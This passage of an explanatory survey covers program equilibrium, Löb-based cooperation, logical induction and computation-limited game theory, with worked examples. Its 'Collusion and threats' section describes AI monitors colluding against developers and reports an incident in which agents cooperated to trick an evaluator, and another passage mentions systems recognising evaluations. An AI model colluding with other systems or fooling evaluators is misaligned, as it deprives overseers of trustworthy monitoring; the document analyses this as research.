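If the programs all see the same random numbers, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its reservation value. Without shared random numbers, they cannot reach all of these outcomes, as an example with three pirates shows. The pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer is useless against a defector.

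The threat of two lawyers is not enough to deter defection, even though a defector who faces both gets 9 instead of 10. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two detects this in its simulations at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games, and the first pirate averages at least 10.75. If they punish it by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game.

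Running more simulations can help in other games. Suppose Alice has 3 dollars, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends the money, it doubles, and Bob either returns 4 dollars or keeps all 6. Alice's program could simulate Bob's once and send the money only if the simulated Bob returns 4. If Bob's program keeps everything with probability q, his expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. When q is between 0 and 1/2, this is more than the 2 dollars he would get by always returning 4. If Alice's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if Bob returns 4 in both, his expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2.

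### Company bylaws as programs

Critch and colleagues also use programs to model human institutions. A company can read another company's bylaws much as a program reads source code. They imagine two institutions, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel, and both institutions sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. The members of each institution read it and conclude that the other will cooperate, so they cooperate too, as their own policy requires. The document is not a contract and contains no penalties. Its reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid.

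Some institutions cooperate only because they know too little about each other to predict defection. If they become more transparent, each may defect because it expects the other to, as with CupodBot. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt policies like DupocBot's before they become more transparent.

The analogy is loose because the theorem's proof requires a language that can describe its own proofs and measure their length, whereas bylaws leave room for interpretation and staff may not follow them. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a more direct proof that would resemble the reasoning in the signed document, and they list this as the first of ten open problems in their paper.

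They also argue that mutual transparency is less demanding than it seems. For two players to play a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game, each must already have good reason to expect the other's strategy. Whatever gave them this knowledge, such as a discussion or a mediator, could often have revealed binding commitments instead, which could support a better outcome.

Their other open problems include whether two DupocBots could run on an ordinary computer, how a population that contains them would evolve, and whether PrudentBot can work with proofs of limited length. They also ask what happens when DupocBot plays against CupodBot, and conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot should be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But the symmetry might be incomplete,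 because the proof-checking part of each program does not swap the words "cooperate" and "defect".

### A computer-checked theory

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system of their own. In this system, swapping the symbols for the two actions turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so DupocBot's search succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Both searches therefore fail, whatever the limit k. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

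Duclaux and colleagues also corrected one of the earlier paper's examples, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. This happens for the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem, which is that a proof of the conditional would make the conditional true.

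A PrudentBot with proofs of limited length is possible, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with a copy of itself. To cooperate, it would have to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which means proving that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. That proof may itself need more than k characters. Whether it fits is related to an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. If it fits, PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. Otherwise, PrudentBot and its opponent defect in both matchups.

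Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on open questions like the one about PrudentBot.

Duclaux and colleagues used these results to simulate populations made up of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. The simulation used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They ran 1,000 populations with randomly chosen starting mixtures. If proofs of failed searches are assumed to be too long to fit within the search limit, all 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If such proofs are assumed to fit,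 959 of them did.

DupocBot was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight programs. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent when Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot.

### Partial transparency

Agents will often know something about each other without being able to read each other's full code. For example, they may know only that they come from the same company, or they may be able to test each other without seeing how the other works. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each of the eight programs it might face. The program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, where α measures the program's caution. Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about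 the opponent's identity that this information removes.

At a caution level of 0.8, when opponents with similar behaviour are hard to tell apart, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold depends on how cautious the programs are and on what makes two programs look alike:

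| Caution α | Transparency needed if programs with similar behaviour look alike | Transparency needed if programs with similar code look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These thresholds also assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit. If they do fit, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but when caution is high, it also appears over some ranges of low transparency and then disappears again. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than the general pattern.

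A more general theorem in the same paper covers games in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. The opponent then cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. If neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the underlying game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Information about an opponent therefore helps only if it reveals how the opponent will act. Testing reveals this only if the opponent cannot tell a test from the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues note the same concern about AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

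### Language models and neural networks

Language models can read and write code, so they offer a way to play program games without formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent's policy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response, then revises it using the game score and the results of tests for coding errors. The method worked in several coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025) as the first work to use language models to read programs in this way.

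Agents in coordination and foraging tasks gain by working together, so these successes are weak evidence about games with a strong temptation to defect. FairBot cannot be exploited because it can prove only true statements, but a program that relied on a language model's judgement could misjudge its opponent, and an opponent might write misleading code on purpose.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replaced programs with numbers that a learning algorithm can adjust. In the simplest version, each player i chooses a number θᵢ and cooperates with probability

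σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's number. When γ is 0, neither responds at all.

Suppose both numbers start near 0, so that each player cooperates about half the time. If a player raises its number slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises, and the other player's rises γ times as much. With the usual payoffs, a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 points if the other player cooperates. A selfish learner therefore moves towards cooperation when 2γ is greater than 1, that is, when γ is above 1/2.

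In this version the coupling is fixed in advance, so a player cannot choose to ignore the other. Todorov and colleagues also trained small neural networks that had to learn the coupling. Networks that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but networks that started with no coupling did not reliably reach them, much like the untrained networks in the similarity-score experiments.

### Collusion and threats

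Cooperation between programs benefits the players, but it may harm other people. AI developers sometimes have one system criticise or monitor another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means colluding against the developers. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments are far simpler than those agents, so the results show only that transparency could make collusion easier. Developers who rely on this kind of monitoring may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. Owners who want their agents to cooperate would not want those limits.

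Programs can also make threats credible. Suppose Row and Column both submit a program that defects unless the other program is identical to it. If the two are identical, the program always cooperates when playing as Column and cooperates with probability 2/3 when playing as Row. Row then averages 7/3 and Column 4/3. This is a program equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. Unlike a player in a repeated game, the program punishes automatically, so Column does better to accept 4/3 than to hold out for an even split and get 1.

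## Logical induction and agents uncertain about each other's reasoning

A program that has its opponent's source code may still be unable to predict the opponent. Running the code may take too long, and a search for a proof of what the opponent will do may fail. If the opponent is deterministic, its code already settles what it will do, so the program has all the facts it needs but lacks the time to work out what follows from them.

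*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. Suppose an observer knows which program a computer runs but not what it will output. The uncertainty is empirical if the output depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see. It is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and the observer has not yet worked this out. Thinking harder helps only with logical uncertainty.

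Probability theory does not allow the second case, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes is called *logical omniscience*. It also rules out uncertainty about a deterministic program. If Bob's program will cooperate, this follows from its code and input, so anyone who knows both must give cooperation a probability of 1.

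A standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can construct such a set just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no *efficient* betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from the reasoner while risking a limited amount.

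### Prices for statements

Each day, a *logical inductor* gives every statement in a formal language a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the statement's probability. A share in a statement is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and traders can buy or sell shares at the day's price. A *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

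A *trader* is a strategy that sets how many shares of each statement to buy or sell each day, based on the prices so far. It is *efficient* if computing its trades for day n takes at most polynomial time in n. The value of its holdings depends on which statements are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all such assignments, is bounded below but not above. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

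For example, suppose Alice uses such a market to predict Bob's program, which always outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". In one round, a share in "Bob cooperates" costs 20 cents and a share in "Bob defects" costs 30 cents. A trader that exploits the link between the two statements buys ten shares of each, for 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process shows that one of the statements must be true, the shares are worth 10 dollars together, so the trader gains 5 dollars whatever Bob does. If the market keeps making this mistake, a trader that waits for each profit before buying again never risks more than 5 dollars, and its gains grow without limit. If the prices added up to more than 1 dollar, a trader could profit by selling both. A logical inductor's prices for the two statements must therefore approach a total of 1 dollar.

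Garrabrant and colleagues give a version of this example in which neither statement can be proved, but it can be proved that at least one of them is true. The trader still profits, because its shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining assignment. To count as exploiting the market, a trader must also have a limit on its possible losses. A trader that buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 does not qualify if it risks more each time, even if it profits on each batch.

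### How the algorithm sets prices

The prices depend on what the traders order, and the orders depend on the prices. To make this circular dependence solvable, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. One such trader compares the prices of a statement and its double negation, which must have the same truth value, and its trade shrinks to zero as the gap between them closes. If one is 10 cents cheaper, the trader buys a tenth of a share of it and sells a tenth of a share of the other, for a gain of 1 cent.

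The day's prices then come from a fixed-point theorem, as Nash's equilibria do. The theorem is applied to an adjustment that takes any set of prices, adds to each price the number of shares that the traders together want to buy at those prices (or subtracts the number they want to sell), and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the orders for each statement cancel out, unless the traders still want to buy at a price of 1 or sell at a price of 0, and neither trade can make money. For example, if one trader orders 0.9 − p shares at price p and another orders 2(0.6 − p), the total is 2.1 − 3p. This is zero at a price of 0.7, where the first trader buys 0.2 of a share and the second sells 0.2.

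The full algorithm has to deal with infinitely many traders:

1. It lists all efficient traders and admits the kth on day k.
2. It runs copies of each trader with different budgets, so that no copy can lose more than a fixed amount, and scales down the copies so that their total possible loss is finite.
3. It adds up all their orders, as if a single large trader had placed them.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars from its day-n orders, whatever turns out to be true.

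The large trader's total gain is therefore always less than 1 dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader would too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

Continuity also lets the inductor handle an opponent that always does the opposite of what a learner expects. This opponent shows heads on day n exactly when that day's price for "the opponent shows heads on day n" is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, the price converges to 50 cents and stays so close to it that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Agents with a reflective oracle also end up predicting even odds, but a logical inductor is computable.

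### What an inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from the criterion. A typical proof describes a trader that would exploit the market if the property failed:

| Suppose that | A trader could then |
|---|---|
| The price of a statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 | Buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and gain 20 cents each time |
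| A statement still costs 90 cents after its proof appears | Buy a share every day and gain 10 cents on each |
| In an easily listed series of theorems, the nth often costs less than 90 cents on day n | Buy a share, wait for the proof, gain 10 cents and repeat |

The price of every statement therefore converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability. The price of a theorem converges to 1 and the price of a contradiction to 0.

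For predicting programs, the most useful of these properties is the inductor's ability to learn a pattern before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, nobody can prove this in general, and each output takes far longer to compute than the last. As n grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1, even if the computation finishes long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, in their telling, verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

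If no efficient method can find a pattern, the inductor uses frequencies as its probabilities. For example, it gives a probability of about 10 per cent to a very distant digit of π being a 7. Similarly, if Bob cooperates in 70 per cent of rounds and no efficient test can find any other pattern in his choices, the probability it gives to "Bob cooperates" approaches 70 per cent.

Inductors are also calibrated. Of the statements to which they assign a probability of about 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are true in the long run, provided that this frequency converges. If it doesn't, an inductor can look badly calibrated for long periods, unless it learns whether each statement is true before it assigns a probability to the next. Players in a repeated game get this feedback when they see each other's moves.

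An inductor's beliefs about itself also become accurate. It learns what its own probabilities are, and its current probability for a statement approaches the probability it expects to assign later. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, then on that assumption it already gives the statement at least 95 per cent. Statements about the inductor's own future probabilities can be exceptions.

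A logical inductor can also learn to trust the deductive process. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic comes to assign high probability to the claim that the axioms produce no contradiction within any computable length of proof. This kind of statement was the obstacle for a PrudentBot with proofs of limited length, but high probability doesn't remove the obstacle because PrudentBot needs a proof.

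### Slow convergence and statements about every round

None of these guarantees gives a useful bound on how long a price takes to converge. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. Anyone with this rule could test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day the rule gave for it. The search finds a proof if there is one. Otherwise, the price converges to something below 1 and eventually fails this check. But no algorithm can decide which statements are provable, so no such rule exists.

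The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A market that satisfies it would still do so if every price were set to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent who meets an opponent only once will have an inductor that has learned enough by then. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they leave open whether a version with a limited subject and simple traders would work well.

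Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that an inductor makes no use of the words "for all" and "there exists", so it does not show how the probability of a general claim relates to the probabilities of its instances. They also object that it assumes its formal theory without giving a reason to trust it.

They propose a different market, in which a share is the right to play a game. The holder of a share in "there is an x such that..." may exchange it for the claim that at least one of a finite set of examples works. For a claim about all x, an opponent picks a finite set of cases, and the holder must accept a claim about those instead. Suppose the claim is that after every round, Bob's program will cooperate in some later round. No finite record of his moves could prove or refute this. In the game, the opponent names some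 rounds, the holder answers each with one or more later rounds, and the holder wins if every answer includes a round in which Bob cooperates. The price is what traders will pay to play, which depends on their ability to find good answers. So, unlike in an ordinary prediction market, a trader may have no reason to push the price to its own probability for the claim.

### Inductors that play each other

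*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers inductors that repeatedly play the same game. Each usually chooses the action its prices give the highest expected payoff, but occasionally tries another. If the players are similarly strong, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the correlated equilibria of the one-round game. The proof adapts a 1997 result about players who learn to make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves.

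In Aumann's game of chicken, for example, daring is the best response when the other player yields with a probability above 2/3. Suppose an inductor dares in some rounds because it expects the other player to yield with probability 0.7, and in others because it expects 0.9. Since the inductor is calibrated, the other player yields in about 70 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second. The frequency over all the rounds in which the inductor dares is between these figures, so daring is still the best response to it. The same holds for each action of each player, as a correlated equilibrium requires.

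The result depends on a condition the post calls "no subjective dependencies", which requires that, in the long run, a player's own choice not change what it expects the others to do. The condition can fail if one player is much stronger. An example is matching pennies between a weak inductor that wants the pennies to differ and a strong one that wants them to match, with a tiny prize for the weak one if both show heads. The strong inductor can predict everything except the weak one's occasional experiments. Since the weak inductor can fool its opponent only when it experiments, it settles for showing heads and collecting the tiny prize. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because the weak inductor would win if it switched to tails while the other still showed heads.

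Two inductors of similar strength may still not satisfy the condition. If they run the same program, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, and the post does not prove that this evidence disappears in the long run.

The equilibrium the players reach can depend on accidents in their early beliefs. In another game of chicken, suppose a wealthy trader in the first player's market makes yielding look bad on even days, while one in the second player's market does the same on odd days. Each player learns to yield on the days when the other dares, so the date coordinates them as a traffic light would. This pattern can persist after both traders run out of money, because a player that experiments with daring on the wrong day crashes. The post offers this as a plausible sketch, not a proof.

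Much simpler learners can reach correlated equilibria too. Hart and Mas-Colell proved this in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* for players who switch strategies with probabilities proportional to their regret at not having used the alternatives before. The inductor result extends this kind of learning to players who reason about computations they cannot finish. It does not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

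### Logical time

Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate because each can respond to what the other did before. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) argues that players who reason about each other can do the same in a game they play only once.

Demski starts with a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and chooses another move. Her actual move depends on the imagined game, so Demski describes the imagined game as earlier in "logical time", even though nobody played it. An agent facing a new decision can likewise look at simpler versions of it, including the same game between the same players with less time to think. These versions give a one-off game a kind of history, so an agent could play tit-for-tat by cooperating if a simpler version of its opponent cooperated. The programs of Cooper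 and colleagues similarly simulate earlier rounds of a game that is played only once.

An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later in logical time, which isn't always an advantage. In the game of chicken, a player does well if the other predicts that it will dare, because the other will then yield. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the other's choice, as if each came after the other, and Demski suggests this may be a flaw in the concept.

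If every game is a repeated game, the folk theorem applies to every game, and it allows almost any outcome, including nearly constant defection. The players cannot learn which strategy is best by replaying the whole repeated game, because that would just be a longer repeated game. To learn, they must remember earlier plays, and then each player's past behaviour still influences how the others act.

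Demski criticises the correlated-equilibrium result because its agents ignore this influence. Suppose each version of an agent faces an opponent that copies the move of the agent's previous version. A version that defects against a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2, and its defection lowers the payoffs only of later versions. If each version cares only about its own game, they all defect, and every version after the first gets 1, although all of them could have had 2 by cooperating.

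Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and discourages attempts to define it. A reader of his post asked when agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time. Two agents that disagree about which simpler games count as their game's history may see different records of cooperation.

### Actions that an agent never takes

An agent needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and a logical inductor does not reliably provide this. The five-and-ten problem, which the agent that reasoned by proof got wrong, shows why. Suppose that every day an agent uses its inductor to estimate how much money it would get by taking the five-dollar bill and how much by taking the ten, then takes the bill with the higher estimate.

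Traders can make conditional bets on what an action will yield, which are void if the agent does something else. Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market. It bets that taking the five will yield 5 dollars and that taking the ten will yield nothing. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the five. The first bet is correct and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same every day. If another trader bet that taking the ten would yield 10 dollars, that bet would also be void. The agent can therefore take the five forever without anyone exploiting the market.

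A simple remedy in this case is to use an inductor whose beliefs agree with everything already proved. It will value the ten correctly, because it is easy to prove that taking the ten yields 10 dollars. But the remedy fails when the consequences of an action are too hard to prove in time, as they often are when they depend on another agent's response.

Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how to reason about what would happen if a deterministic agent acted differently than it does, a problem familiar from functional decision theory. Before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such counterfactuals while a proof is still far off, but the logical induction criterion does not guarantee it.

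### Exploration and its costs

One way to make the agent test its beliefs is to have it take any action whose predicted probability falls below some small number ε. Bets on that action are then sometimes settled, and traders with false beliefs about it lose money. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent learns to take the ten except in about a fraction ε of rounds. The drawback is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. With ε at 1 per cent, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions would take a bad action about ten times.

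Exploration can also mislead an agent whose payoff depends on predictions of its actions. Suppose the agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus 100 dollars multiplied by the probability that its own inductor assigns to its taking the five. If it reliably took the five, it would get about 105 dollars a day. But the inductor cannot predict on which days the agent will explore, so on those days the bonus is the same whichever bill it takes, and the ten always looks 5 dollars better. The agent learns to take the ten, the inductor learns to predict this, and the agent ends up with little more than 10 dollars a day.

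The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar strength that tries to match the agent's move. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the agent defects as an experiment, the opponent does not foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. This happens because the agent learns from its experiments, which are not correlated with the opponent's choices as its ordinary choices are.

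A third difficulty remains even if the predictor can foresee the experiments. Suppose the agent, but not a powerful predictor, sees the result of a fair coin toss before choosing a bill. On heads, the agent receives an extra 100 dollars if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five on tails. Taking the ten on heads and the five on tails earns an average of (110 + 5)/2 = 57.50 dollars. But once the agent has seen tails, it can no longer get the bonus, and the ten is worth more than the five. Once it has seen heads, it can no longer affect what it would have done on tails. It therefore always takes the ten and averages 10 dollars. People face a similar choice when they are asked questions and have nothing to hide. If they refuse to answer anyway, their silence won't give them away when they do have a secret.

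An updateless agent would follow the better policy because it chooses using its prior. A logical inductor has no comparable prior to go back to, because its probabilities change when it computes as well as when it observes. Its earlier probabilities may also be poor, because it assigned them before it had learned how the predictor works.

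## Rational choice under limited computation

A logical inductor gives an agent sensible beliefs about facts it has no time to work out. The agent still has to decide what to do and how much computing the decision is worth. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates this with a guessing game. A player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. Traditional game theory ignores the effort of computing, so its solution is to work out the answer however large the number is. Most people would decline once finding the answer took more effort than the extra dollar was worth.

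A player who has not computed the answer does better to decline than to guess. Guessing pays more than declining only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 1,002. About 3 per cent of odd numbers near 2^100 are prime, so a player who always answered "not prime" would lose about 27 dollars per game on average.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

One response is to judge the agent's program rather than its individual choices. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program the agent's machine can run would do better in the environment the agent faces. In the guessing game, the best program for a slow machine might test small numbers and decline the rest.

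The program that does best overall doesn't have to give the best answer to every input. A program that always prints "prime" takes almost no time and earns 2 dollars when the number is prime, but it would lose an average of about 971 dollars per game over all odd numbers near 2^100.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that people can construct bounded-optimal programs, and identified a class of designs whose best configuration can be found efficiently. They also proposed a weaker, asymptotic standard that may be easier to meet. In general, though, finding the best program is hard, and the designer now faces that difficulty instead of the agent. If other designers are also choosing programs, the best choice depends on theirs, so the designers have to predict one another just as the agents did.

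### Charging players for computation

Halpern and Pass model the burden of computing with *machine games*, in which each player chooses a program and receives a utility that depends on the actions taken and on the programs' complexity. Complexity may stand for running time, memory or program length.

Such a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, or 2 for using one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as any mixture before the subtraction, and less is subtracted for it, so neither player randomises. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

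The equilibrium can disappear even when randomising carries no penalty of its own. Suppose computation is penalised only after the first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses fair coins for a limited time can produce only probabilities that are multiples of some power of 1/2, so it cannot play each move with probability exactly 1/3. But it can come extremely close, so the game has an approximate equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, can randomise among them without penalty, and have computable payoffs.

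For any computable set of strategies in a machine game, some choice of computational costs makes those strategies dominant. A machine game therefore explains behaviour only if there is independent evidence for the costs.

### Players with small memories

Limits on memory can make cooperation possible. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, the argument for defecting works backward from the last round, so a player must be able to tell when that round has come. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the opponent's action together determine its next state. It may have too few states to count the rounds, which would leave it unable to recognize the last one.

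Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which needs two states. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can gain only by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. An automaton needs N states to do this in a game of N rounds. If it returned to an earlier state while the opponent kept cooperating, it would repeat the cycle and never defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both automata have at least two states but fewer than N. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, credits this solution to Abraham Neyman, who published it in 1985.

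Neyman's result also covers automata large enough to count the rounds. Suppose the game has n rounds, mutual cooperation pays 3, and each automaton has between n^(1/k) and n^k states for some k. Then, roughly as stated in Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/k per round. The equilibrium strategies use up the automata's memory by making each player remember a short history of random moves.

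Halpern and Pass consider these strategies too complex to explain why people cooperate, and subtract points for using memory instead. In their version, each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory, but counting rounds does. With their payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 2 points, discounted by the number of rounds played. In a game of 50 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted gain is about 0.01 points, so a memory penalty of 0.02 is enough to make tit-for-tat an equilibrium. In a short game, the same penalty may be too small. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by giving people a counter that shows how many rounds remain.

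In an infinitely repeated game, penalizing memory use can undermine cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, study automata whose average payoff is reduced by a fixed amount for each state they have. If both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, neither ever uses its punishment state. Each would get a higher net payoff by switching to a one-state automaton that always cooperates, but the other could then exploit it.

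Cooperation can survive if the players use every state. Suppose each automaton defects for two rounds and then cooperates, and starts again if the other departs from this pattern. It has three states, so at a cost of λ per state each player gets 2 − 3λ. An automaton with fewer states cannot count through the opening, so the best it can do is always defect. It then gets 1, 1 and 3 in turn, an average of 5/3, and pays for one state. Following the pattern is at least as good if

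2 − 3λ ≥ 5/3 − λ,

which means that λ is at most 1/6. Muhammad and Joseph's formula gives 1/6 as the highest cost at which any equilibrium leads to lasting mutual cooperation with these payoffs. But if the players may replace their automata during the game, each will discard the opening states after using them, and no positive cost is low enough.

These results depend on how complexity is measured. Tit-for-tat incurs no extra complexity penalty in Halpern and Pass's model, but in Muhammad and Joseph's it needs a second state that is never used when both players cooperate. Both models also assume that the players already know which program is best, and neither counts the computation needed to find it.

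### An offer that an omniscient agent cannot evaluate

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask instead how an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. They begin with the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, in which an agent chooses between two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

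Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every consequence of its own code, and takes whichever option it knows to be worth more. If it is going to choose the safe option, it knows that the other option is worth 1, so it chooses the other. If it is going to choose the other option, it knows that option is worth 0, so it chooses the safe one. Either way there is a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. The example is artificial, but the same contradiction can arise in a game when one player benefits from proving another's prediction wrong.

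In their theory, an agent faces a series of decision problems. In each one, it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not take, so it doesn't need to specify what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The agent is *myopic*, meaning that it tries to get the highest reward in the present round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

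### Promises and tests

The agent learns by comparing hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is *no overestimation*. If eₜ is the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, then as the number of rounds T grows, the average

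(1/T) Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ)

must be at most 0 in the limit. An agent could satisfy this by always estimating 0, so the condition does not constrain its choices by itself.

The other condition is *coverage*. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some chosen set of rounds. The hypothesis's record is

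Σ (rₜ − hₜ),

where hₜ is its promise and the sum covers the rounds in which the agent tested it. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record falls without limit over the rounds in which it is rejected. An agent can therefore keep turning down a better offer only if such offers have repeatedly disappointed it.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that took the five forever would fail this condition, because a hypothesis that recommended the ten and promised 10 dollars would outbid the agent every day without ever failing a test.

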